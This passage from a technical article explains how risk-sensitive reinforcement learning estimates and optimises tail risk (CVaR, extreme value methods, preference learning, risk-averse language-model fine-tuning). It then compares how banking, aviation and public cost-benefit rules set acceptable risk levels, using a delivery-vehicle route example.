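runs, which is about 38,000 for the fast route. If the crash probability is 1 in 10,000, the two figures rise to about 30,000 and 3.8 million.

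The same shortage affects estimates of CVaR. The fast route's true 5% CVaR is −320. A designer could estimate it by running the route 100 times and averaging the five worst returns.

| Crashes in 100 runs | Probability | Estimated 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 100 |
| 1 | 37% | −320 |
| 2 | 18% | −740 |
| 3 or more | 8% | −1,160 or lower |

More than a third of the time, the estimate is 100, so the designer wrongly ranks the fast route above the slow one, which scores 70. At the 1% level, the estimate would depend on a single run.

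Two theoretical results describe how the difficulty grows as the outcomes get rarer. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) proves that the error in a learned CVaR is at most $\delta/\sqrt{\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the fraction of worst outcomes that CVaR averages and $\delta$ is the typical error in the learned percentiles. At the 1% level, the error can be as large as ten times $\delta$. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Ma and colleagues, 2022) bounds how far a learning system falls short of the best policy over $K$ runs. For CVaR, the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{K}/\tau$, so guaranteeing the same average shortfall per run takes 100 times as many runs at the 1% level as at the 10% level. Both results are upper limits, so an easy task may need fewer runs.

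### Learning the whole distribution

Standard reinforcement learning estimates the average future return of each action. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution, so the designer can apply a risk measure to it. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, describe a common version, the implicit quantile network. Its inputs are a state, an action and a percentile, and its output is the predicted return at that percentile. In outline, it works as follows:

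1. Run the current policy and store every step.
2. For a stored step, add the reward to the discounted return that the network predicts for the next state at a random percentile.
3. Compare this sum with the network's prediction for the present state and action. At the 5th percentile, an error counts 0.95 if the sum is below the prediction and 0.05 if it is above. The prediction settles where 5% of the sums fall below it.
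4. To choose an action by its 5% CVaR, average the predictions at percentiles between 0 and 5.

Choosing the best CVaR at every step optimises neither the static nor the nested objective. Zhang and colleagues add that designers often train the policy on the mean, or on one fixed CVaR level per run, and then vary the level when the vehicle is in use, so the policy has had little training in changing its caution partway through a run. Their method varies the weights on the percentiles during training and, in use, picks the action with the best score under the least favourable weights. In simulated navigation tasks, this reduced collisions and increased successes.

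A network cannot learn about extreme costs that are missing from its training data. Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* that batches of stored experience may contain almost no extreme costs, so that the highest percentiles of cost give the system little more information than the mean does. They smooth the data by replacing each observed cost with a small bell curve. This fills the gaps between observed costs, but it gives no information about a kind of accident that never occurred in training.

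### Blindness to success

Another approach adjusts the policy directly. A policy gradient method runs the policy many times, then changes its parameters $\theta$ to make the actions in good runs more likely. The CVaR version uses only the worst runs:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau\approx\frac{1}{\tau N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le q}(R_i-q)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, $R_i$ is the return of run $i$, and $q$ is the estimated VaR, the return at the edge of the worst fraction of runs. The further a run falls below $q$, the more the update reduces the probability of its actions. A 5% level means discarding 95% of the runs (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025, *Return Capping*). In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) updated their policies after every 20 runs, so at their 10% level the CVaR gradient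 used only two.

The update can also be zero. If a policy always takes the fast route, 82% of batches of 20 runs contain no crash. Every return in those batches equals $q$, so every term is zero and the policy does not change.

Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call a related failure "blindness to success". Early in training on a maze, most runs never reach the goal and get the same low return. If one run reaches it, its return is above $q$, so the method discards the only useful example. They prove that when a fraction $\beta > \tau$ of runs ties for the lowest return, the chance of avoiding this failure falls exponentially as $\beta-\tau$ grows.

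One of their remedies is to start with the ordinary mean and tighten the level gradually, although Mead and colleagues warn that the policy may then stay stuck on the risk-neutral solution. Another is to sample dangerous conditions more often. If a simulator raises the fast route's crash probability from 1% to 20%, 14 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. The designer must then weight each crash by one twentieth to correct for the change. This works only if the designer controls the simulator's randomness and knows which conditions are dangerous.

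Mead and colleagues propose return capping as a remedy. It keeps every run but lowers any return above a cap to the cap. They prove that the policy with the highest average capped return also has the highest CVaR, provided the cap equals the VaR of the best CVaR policy. For the two routes at the 5% level, the right cap is 70. The fast route then averages 0.99 × 70 − 20 = 49.3 and the slow route averages 70. If the cap is above about 91, the fast route averages more, so the method wrongly picks it. The right cap is usually unknown, so the algorithm estimates it from recent runs.

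Luo and Delage instead add a second gradient, based on the VaR at random levels within the tail. CVaR is the average of these VaRs, so the target stays the same, but the second gradient can use every run. They have not proved that the method always converges to the best policy.

Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, estimate, for each action, the probability that the run will end in the tail and the expected return if it does. They also vary the threshold during training so that the agent tries both bold and cautious behaviour. In their tests, the agent still found the safer path only when training started from estimates learned by a risk-neutral policy.

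The evidence on which remedy works best is mixed. Mead and colleagues tested return capping in a simulated maze where a guard may impose a heavy penalty. All six runs learned the safe path, while none of the runs with the plain CVaR gradient reached the goal. In Luo and Delage's version of the maze, their own method found the safe path consistently, but return capping did not. The choice of cap may explain the difference. Luo and Delage used the theoretically correct value, but Mead and colleagues had found that a lower starting cap worked better in mazes because a high one led policies to converge on the short, guarded path.

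### Extrapolating from moderate losses

A designer with too few runs in the tail can fit a curve to the moderately bad ones and extend it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, supplies the curve. For many distributions, the amount by which losses exceed a high threshold $u$ roughly follows a generalised Pareto distribution, with a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\xi$. A larger $\xi$ means that extreme losses are more common. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, estimate the average loss over the worst fraction $\tau$ as

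$$u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right],\qquad s=\frac{P(\text{loss}>u)}{\tau}$$

When $\xi$ is zero, the bracket becomes $1+\ln s$.

Suppose 100 runs out of 1,000 lose more than 50, and their losses exceed 50 by 20 on average. The worst 0.1% contains only one run, but the formula uses all 100 to estimate the average loss in that worst 0.1%. The estimate is 162 if $\xi$ is 0 and 243 if $\xi$ is 0.25. The designer has to estimate $\xi$ from the same 100 runs, so the result can be quite uncertain.

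The method assumes that the runs are independent, that the curve fits above the threshold, and that $\xi$ is below 1, because the average loss is infinite when $\xi$ is 1 or more. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) notes that too low a threshold can cause a large bias, but a higher one leaves fewer runs to fit. The paper's algorithm tests possible thresholds and uses the ordinary CVaR estimate if none passes. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that passing the test doesn't prove that the curve is right. In normal conditions on a financial hedging problem, their policies behaved much like policies trained on ordinary CVaR, but they lost less in extreme market scenarios.

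Extrapolation also requires moderate losses to be informative about extreme ones, which is plausible for market losses or flood levels. The fast route has no moderate losses, because every trip returns either 100 or −2,000, so a sample without a crash contains no losses to extrapolate from. The designer could record near misses, for example by measuring the smallest distance to another vehicle, but a sudden brake failure may cause a crash with no near misses before it.

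### What cautious training gains and costs

*DiffCVaR* (2026) tested a CVaR-based navigation method against ordinary reinforcement learning in conditions harder than those in training.

| Test | Method | Collisions | Timeouts | Mean return | Mean travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More obstacles | Ordinary | 57.6% | 0% | 1.40 | 5.85 |
| More obstacles | *DiffCVaR* | 7.8% | 4.0% | 2.53 | 16.25 |
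| Larger obstacles | Ordinary | 50.4% | 0% | 1.84 | 6.03 |
| Larger obstacles | *DiffCVaR* | 3.2% | 1.6% | 3.10 | 14.47 |

The cautious method took longer than the ordinary method but earned no less reward, although collisions may have cut many of the ordinary method's runs short. Another CVaR-based controller in the first test collided in 59.6% of runs, so using CVaR does not guarantee an improvement. Collisions that happen in half of all runs are also not rare, and avoiding them raises the mean as well as the CVaR.

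Enwerem and colleagues trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach goals while avoiding obstacles and restricted areas. Over 100 test runs, it reached 239 goals with no safety term in training, 329 with a penalty on the average cost of violations, and 448 with a penalty on their CVaR. The average violation cost was 0.05, 0.06 and 0.05 respectively, so the CVaR penalty made the robot more successful without clearly making it safer. The results were identical at the 10% and 5% levels.

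In Kim and Min's grid, the agent earns about 50 for reaching the goal, loses about 50 for hitting an obstacle and loses 1 for every other move. Risk-neutral training gave a 10% CVaR of −58.37, compared with −55.84 for their method and −53.34 for the best possible policy. Even the best figure is below −50, which suggests that the best possible policy still hits an obstacle in close to 10% of runs, or more. A policy can therefore improve CVaR and still collide too often for safety-critical use.

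Mead and colleagues' smaller maze shows the tradeoff between caution and average return most clearly. The safe path takes 14 steps instead of 6, which lowers the average return by 8 points but raises the average of the worst 20% of runs from about −40 to −4. Many tests have no such tradeoff. In two of Luo and Delage's three tasks, the risky region adds noise with a mean of zero, so a policy can avoid it without giving up any average reward. These tests show whether an algorithm can learn to be cautious, but not whether caution is worth a lower average reward.

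Keswani and colleagues limited the CVaR of a safety cost instead of its average. On a simulated walking robot with a speed limit, their method had a mean cost of 3.6 and a return of 3,104, while a standard method that limits the average had a mean cost of 13.7 and a return of 1,707. They also changed how the system estimates rewards, so the CVaR limit may not be the main cause of the improvement.

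### When a learner misreads caution

A designer who cannot write down a reward function can infer one by asking people to compare pairs of options. Most methods assume that people rank options by expected utility and make random errors:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(V(A)-V(B))}}$$

Here $V$ is the expected utility of an option, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer errors.

Suppose the fast route's crash probability is 0.1%, and a teacher values a crash at −2,000 but treats this probability as if it were 2%. The teacher scores the fast route at 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 2,000 = 58 and chooses the slow one. A learner that assumes expected utility and uses the true probability can fit this choice only by assigning the crash a value below −29,900. This error matters when a crash becomes likely. The learner would choose a certain loss of 5,000 over a 50% chance of a crash, although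 the teacher considers even a certain crash less bad than that loss.

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested two learners in a simulation where a robot moves among pedestrians and simulated teachers compare its possible actions. Some teachers follow expected utility, and others follow cumulative prospect theory, which overweights small probabilities and counts losses more than gains. One learner assumes expected utility, while the other allows for prospect theory by estimating its parameters together with the reward weights.

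Each learner did best with teachers of its own kind. With prospect-theory teachers, the expected-utility learner kept choosing worse actions even with more comparisons. With expected-utility teachers, the prospect-theory learner was less efficient because of its extra parameters. The experiment shows that a wrong model of the teacher can distort the learned reward, but not that real people follow prospect theory when they judge robots. Tung and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. They also represented each action by only 50 simulated runs, so a collision with a 1% probability would not appear in most samples.

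Separating the value of a crash from the weight the teacher puts on its probability leaves open whether the system should use that weight. If the teacher would not endorse the extra weight on reflection, the system should combine the crash value of −2,000 with the true probability, and it will take the fast route.

Lepel and Barakat (2025), in *A Prospect-Theoretic Policy Gradient Algorithm for Behavioral Alignment in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the extra weight on rare outcomes. They derive a policy gradient for the prospect-theory score of the whole return, assuming the designer already knows people's value and weighting functions. In simulations that included traffic control and electricity management, their method handled large problems better than an earlier method that doesn't use this gradient formula.

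They also prove that the best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose an agent values gains evenly and weights a probability $p$ as $e^{-(-\ln p)^{0.61}}$. A sure 2 scores 2, and a 10% chance of 10 scores 1.90. But a policy that randomly takes the gamble one time in ten scores 2.21, because the formula treats the resulting 1% chance of 10 as nearly 8%. Once the random draw selects the gamble, the agent would rather have the sure 2, so it also needs a way to keep to its plan. An operator may find it hard to defend a safety decision that depended on a random draw.

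### Risk-averse training of language models

Developers often fine-tune language models to maximise the average score from a reward model, a second model trained on people's comparisons of responses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a risk-averse version that maximises the average score over the lowest-scoring fraction of responses. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) tried this approach on GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are small by current standards. The resulting models were more cautious with negative or toxic prompts and performed better over all prompts than conventionally trained ones.

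In *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) skip the separate reward model and apply a nested risk measure at each token, the word or part of a word that the model adds at each step. On three public datasets, they report a better balance between matching human preferences and staying close to the original model. Their method controls the risk that the model drifts from its original behaviour, which is different from the risk that it gives a harmful answer. The approach based on a reward model can also miss harmful answers. If the reward model gives one a high score, it never enters the worst fraction, and the training does nothing to prevent it.

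### Signs of trouble

A policy may appear cautious because it has learned to do nothing. In a simulated betting game, Mead and colleagues gave an agent 16 tokens and six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Trained with the plain CVaR gradient, the agent learned to bet nothing, although other policies had a better CVaR. A designer can detect this by scoring a do-nothing policy alongside the trained one, and by reporting completed tasks and timeouts as well as collisions.

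Large differences between training runs are another warning sign. In a simulated driving task, two of eight runs with one CVaR method never learned to reach the goal. Mead and colleagues left both out of their main graph and showed them in an appendix. A designer who looks only at the average or the best run can miss such failures. The best run may also have been lucky. If ten policies each crash on 1% of trips and the designer tests each on 100 trips, at least one has a 99% chance of a perfect record. The designer should therefore test the chosen policy again on new trips.

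A good CVaR estimate is weak evidence of safety if the test contained no disasters. The fast route's estimated 5% CVaR is 100 whenever the sample has no crash. After $n$ independent runs without a crash, the designer can be 95% confident only that the crash probability is below about $3/n$, so 300 clean runs cannot rule out a rate just under 1%. This limit applies only to the tested conditions, so if the simulator has no icy roads, clean runs give no information about crashes on ice, however many there are.

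## Setting the level of risk

Every risk-sensitive objective contains a number that someone has to choose, such as a percentile, a weight or a permitted probability. This number can affect decisions as much as the choice of measure does. Banking supervisors, aviation regulators and finance ministries have set such numbers for decisions that can end badly, and their methods differ considerably.

### How a CVaR weight changes the route

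If the planner uses the mix of the mean and the 5% CVaR (the average return over the worst 5% of cases), with weight $w$ on the CVaR, the fast route scores $79-399w$ and the slow route scores 70. The slow route therefore scores higher when $w$ exceeds about 0.0226.

For any crash probability $p$ up to 5%, the fast route scores

$$100-2{,}100\,p\,(1+19w)$$

The weight therefore has the same effect as multiplying the crash probability by $1+19w$. The planner takes the fast route only if $p$ is below $1/(70(1+19w))$.

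| Weight on 5% CVaR | Fast route's score | Choice | Highest crash risk the planner accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | Fast | 1 in 70 |
| 0.01 | 75 | Fast | 1 in 83 |
| 0.02 | 71 | Fast | 1 in 97 |
| 0.03 | 67 | Slow | 1 in 110 |
| 0.10 | 39 | Slow | 1 in 203 |
| 0.50 | −120.5 | Slow | 1 in 735 |
| 1 | −320 | Slow | 1 in 1,400 |

The last column will be easier for an operator to judge than the first. It also shows that no weight on the 5% CVaR is strict enough for an operator whose limit is 1 in 10,000. With all the weight on CVaR, that operator would have to define the tail as the worst 0.7% of cases instead of the worst 5%.

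A weight also means little without the CVaR percentile, because the choice flips at a weight of 0.0043 with the 1% CVaR and at 0.048 with the 10% CVaR.

### Bank capital

Banks must hold capital against losses on the assets they trade. According to *Hull and White on the pros and cons of expected shortfall*, regulators based this requirement for almost 20 years on the ten-day 99% VaR, the loss that a bank should exceed in only 1% of ten-day periods. The Basel Committee proposed a change in 2012, and its final standard, published in January 2016, uses the 97.5% expected shortfall, also called the 2.5% CVaR.

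The Basel Committee (2016) said it changed the measure to capture tail risk prudently and to keep banks adequately capitalised when markets are under severe stress. AnalystPrep's *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB)*, a study guide, adds that the old measure gave banks no incentive to monitor tail risk. The table compares the two measures, written as returns so that losses are negative.

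| Distribution of returns | 99% VaR | 97.5% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 100 | −233 | −234 |
| Fast route, 1% crash risk | −2,000 | −740 |
| Fast route, 0.9% crash risk | 100 | −656 |
| Fast route, 0.9% crash risk, crash returns −20,000 | 100 | −7,136 |

If returns are normally distributed, the 97.5% expected shortfall almost equals the 99% value at risk (VaR), so the lower percentile roughly offsets the stricter measure. They differ when large losses are rare, because the 99% VaR leaves out any loss with a probability below 1%, however large.

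Besides setting the percentile, the Basel Committee requires banks to measure expected shortfall under stressed conditions, and it replaced the fixed ten-day horizon with horizons that depend on how quickly a bank could sell each type of asset. A vehicle's designer similarly has to decide whether to test for average weather or a bad winter, and whether to count losses per trip or per year.

Supervisors can check a one-day 99% VaR by counting how often losses exceed it, which should be about two or three days in a 250-day trading year. An average of rare losses is harder to check. Carver reports in *Back-testing expected shortfall* that regulators considered it sufficient to keep testing VaR, although this leaves out the tail, which was the main reason for the move to expected shortfall. A designer who sets a CVaR target faces the same problem and needs other evidence about the outcomes beyond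 the percentile.

The current chapter of the Basel rules, BIS's *Internal models approach*, has an effective date of 1 January 2023, but Basel standards bind banks only once national authorities adopt them. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* describes adoption of the wider package as fragmented, and says the European Union's credit-risk rules depart from it in several ways. In 2025 the European Commission postponed its version of the market-risk rules to January 2027. The measure a bank must use therefore still depends on where it operates.

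### Aircraft failures

Aviation regulators set a separate limit for each level of harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires manufacturers to identify the ways an aircraft's systems can fail, classify each by its worst effects, and show that the serious ones are rare enough. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits on the average probability per flight hour:

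| Class of failure | Typical effect | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly lower safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

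If a trip on the fast route takes an hour and a crash kills two people, the route's crash risk is ten million times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last figure as a share of an overall goal of less than one accident caused by system failures per 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each can have a hundredth of that total, or one per billion hours. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, one failure condition at its limit would cause 0.09 accidents on average, but 100 of them would cause nine.

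No manufacturer can test a system for the three billion failure-free hours needed to demonstrate such a rate directly. The FAA relies instead on analysis of how failures combine. If two independent failures each have a probability of 1 in 100,000 in any hour, the chance that both happen in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. This calculation is wrong if one event, such as a fire, can cause both, so the FAA requires manufacturers to look for common causes.

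The FAA also limits reliance on calculated probabilities through rules that no CVaR weight can express. With narrow exceptions, it does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer considers that failure. Numerical analysis alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is sufficiently rare, because the inputs are too uncertain. For emergency evacuation equipment, the FAA found no way to estimate the relevant probabilities, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations.

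The main weakness of the severity classes is that they don't distinguish between accidents within a class. An accident that kills two people has the same limit as one that kills 300. The limits also don't depend on the value of a flight or the cost of making the aircraft safer.

### Government cost–benefit analysis

Governments usually compare projects and regulations by adding up expected costs and benefits. In the United States, the guidance for this is Circular A-4 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2003 version told agencies to generally assume risk neutrality and to explain any other assumption. OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) replaced it and gave agencies more scope to allow for risk aversion. In January 2025, a presidential order directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one. Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, still supports a revision,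 with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

The British guidance leaves more to judgement. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) tells officials to include the cost of risks in their estimates and then asks decision makers to consider their appetite for risk. If decision makers are particularly risk-averse, a risky option with a high expected value may not be the best value for money. The guidance sets no percentile or weight, so two ministers could reach different decisions from the same analysis.

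The Green Book defines a central estimate as the most likely value and makes the expected value optional. This is another problem, because the most likely return on the fast route is 100, which leaves out the crash, while the expected return of 79 at least includes it. The Green Book also suggests reporting the cost that only one project in ten would exceed, and warns that such figures often miss rare, extreme outcomes. It recommends that officials consider those outcomes in proportion to the decision, but gives no formula for weighing them.

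| | Basel rules | Airworthiness rules | Cost–benefit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they control | Capital held against trading losses | Probability of each failure, by severity | Choice between public projects or regulations |
| Level | Average of the worst 2.5% of cases | About 1 in 1 billion flight hours for catastrophic failures | Risk-neutral by default in the US, left to decision makers in the UK |
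| Who bears the losses | Shareholders first, then creditors and sometimes taxpayers | Passengers, crew and ground staff | The public, often unevenly |
| Main omission | Harm outside the bank | Size of a disaster within its class, and the cost of safety | Spread of outcomes, unless someone chooses to consider it |

The Basel percentile is a poor model for a vehicle that could kill a pedestrian. A bank can hold money to recover from a loss, and its shareholders receive a return for taking the risk, whereas a death cannot be reversed and the pedestrian receives nothing for bearing the risk. The aviation approach fits such harms better, while a CVaR target suits repair bills and late deliveries.

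### Whether catastrophes deserve extra weight

The strongest argument for using expected values in public decisions is that caution about one danger can lead to more deaths elsewhere. Suppose routine accidents kill 100 people each year, and a disaster that would kill 5,000 has a 1% chance of happening each year. An agency can afford to prevent only one of them.

| Programme | Expected deaths per year | Deaths in the worst 1% of years |
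|---|---|---|
| Prevent routine accidents | 50 | 5,000 |
| Prevent the disaster | 100 | 100 |

An agency that minimises expected deaths prevents the routine accidents, while one that puts a weight of just over 1% on the worst 1% of years prevents the disaster and accepts 50 more expected deaths a year. If 100 agencies faced this choice, each with an independent risk of disaster, and all chose to prevent the disaster, 10,000 people would die each year instead of about 5,000.

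The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a version of this argument against the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm before they have proof of it. Precautions can create their own risks. If stricter aircraft rules raise fares, for example, some people will drive instead, and driving kills more people per mile than flying.

But Sunstein also argues, in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), for special attention to catastrophes, partly because they can cause further harm through panic, economic disruption or the failure of institutions. In the example, preventing the disaster would have the higher expected value if these effects made it more than twice as bad as the 5,000 deaths alone. This argument only corrects the estimate of harm, so it is compatible with risk neutrality. Sunstein goes further and suggests that a society may reasonably pay for a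 margin of safety beyond what the expected value justifies, as people do when they buy insurance, provided it considers the cost and the new risks. The reply from the table still applies to this second argument, because someone has to say how many expected deaths the margin is worth.

The economist Martin Weitzman made a different case in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that we have too little experience of extreme climate change to rule out a distribution in which the expected loss depends mostly on the largest loss the analyst includes. Suppose, for example, that each tenfold increase in the size of a loss makes it only five times less likely. Losses of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, with probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 500 and 1 in 2,500, then add 1, 2 and 4 to the expected loss. An analysis that leaves out the most extreme losses may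 therefore miss most of the expected loss.

William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman's result holds only under special conditions, including a sufficiently thick tail and a utility function that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Robert Pindyck pointed out that the expected loss is finite if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. Arrow proposed the same remedy for the St. Petersburg game. But the analyst still has to choose the limit, and the recommended policy may depend on it.

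Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, advised HM Treasury on the rate at which it reduces the value of future benefits. They doubt Arrow and Lind's argument that governments can ignore risk, and recommend a standard rate of 3% a year, including 1 percentage point for risk. For projects that protect society against severe shocks, such as pandemic preparedness, they recommend 1.5%. The lower rate would give these projects extra weight, since a benefit of £1,000 in 30 years would be worth £640 today instead of £412.

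Their reasoning is that such projects pay off when people are poorer and each pound matters more. With the curvature they recommend for the utility function, an extra pound is worth about 2.4 times as much to someone whose income has halved. Both this reasoning and Weitzman's argument use ordinary expected utility, so neither requires an objective that violates the independence axiom.

The proposal has two limits as a guide to disasters. First, the extra weight depends on how far away the benefit is, rising from 1.5% for a benefit next year to 55% for the same benefit in 30 years. Second, it depends on how much poorer the disaster leaves society, not on how many people it kills. The 5,000 deaths in the example would hardly change average income in a large country, so they get no extra weight under this argument. The actuaries' professional body, the IFoA, welcomed the idea in *Shaping the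 future under uncertainty* (2026) and listed flood defences among its examples. But a flood can be a catastrophe for one district without being a shock to the national economy, so a local defence might not qualify for the lower rate.

The government has since cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, and HM Treasury updated the Green Book's approach to discounting in October 2026. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The university did not specify whether the lower rate for disaster protection was among them, so officials should check the current guidance before using that rate.

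### A procedure for setting the level

The designer and operator of the delivery vehicle could set the level of risk as follows. The figures are for a fleet of 100 vehicles that each make 250 trips a year.

1. **Define the harm and the exposure.** List the harms by severity, and state who would suffer each one. Choose a unit, such as a trip or a year of the whole fleet's operation. Include pedestrians or their representatives in the decision, because they bear a risk that they did not choose.
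2. **Set a total and divide it.** Suppose they accept an average of one fatal crash in ten years. The fleet makes 250,000 trips in that time, so the limit is 1 in 250,000 per trip. If there are five possible causes, each can have a limit of 1 in 1.25 million. Set a separate, stricter limit for a fault that could make many vehicles crash together.
3. **Check the price it implies.** If one point of return is worth $1, refusing to save $30 at a crash risk of 1 in 250,000 values a crash at about $7.5 million. At the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per death, and with one death per crash, the limit should be about 1 in 473,000. The operator should either tighten the limit or explain the difference.
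4. **Translate the limit into the objective.** Using CVaR alone, a limit of 1 in 250,000 requires averaging the worst 0.028% of trips, which is too small a tail to estimate from ordinary test runs. A direct limit on the crash probability, supported by engineering analysis, is more practical. The planner can use a mix of the mean and CVaR for lesser losses.
5. **Find the switching values.** The Green Book uses this term for the value of an assumption at which an option stops being worth choosing. If the estimated crash risk is 1 in 500,000, the estimate can be wrong by a factor of two before the route breaks the original limit. Repeat the calculation for the weight, the percentile and the cost of a crash.
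6. **Stress-test the choice.** Multiply the crash probability by ten, make the failures happen together, and add a failure that the model leaves out. Check whether any single fault could cause a fatal crash, whatever its estimated probability. Then test the cost of caution, for example by asking whether slower deliveries would put more vehicles on the road.
7. **Record the decision and review it.** Write down the level, its unit, the evidence, the implied price, the switching values and the names of those who approved it. Set a review date, and review the level sooner after a crash, a serious near miss or a change in where the vehicles operate. Nobody should change the level just because a preferred route fails the test.
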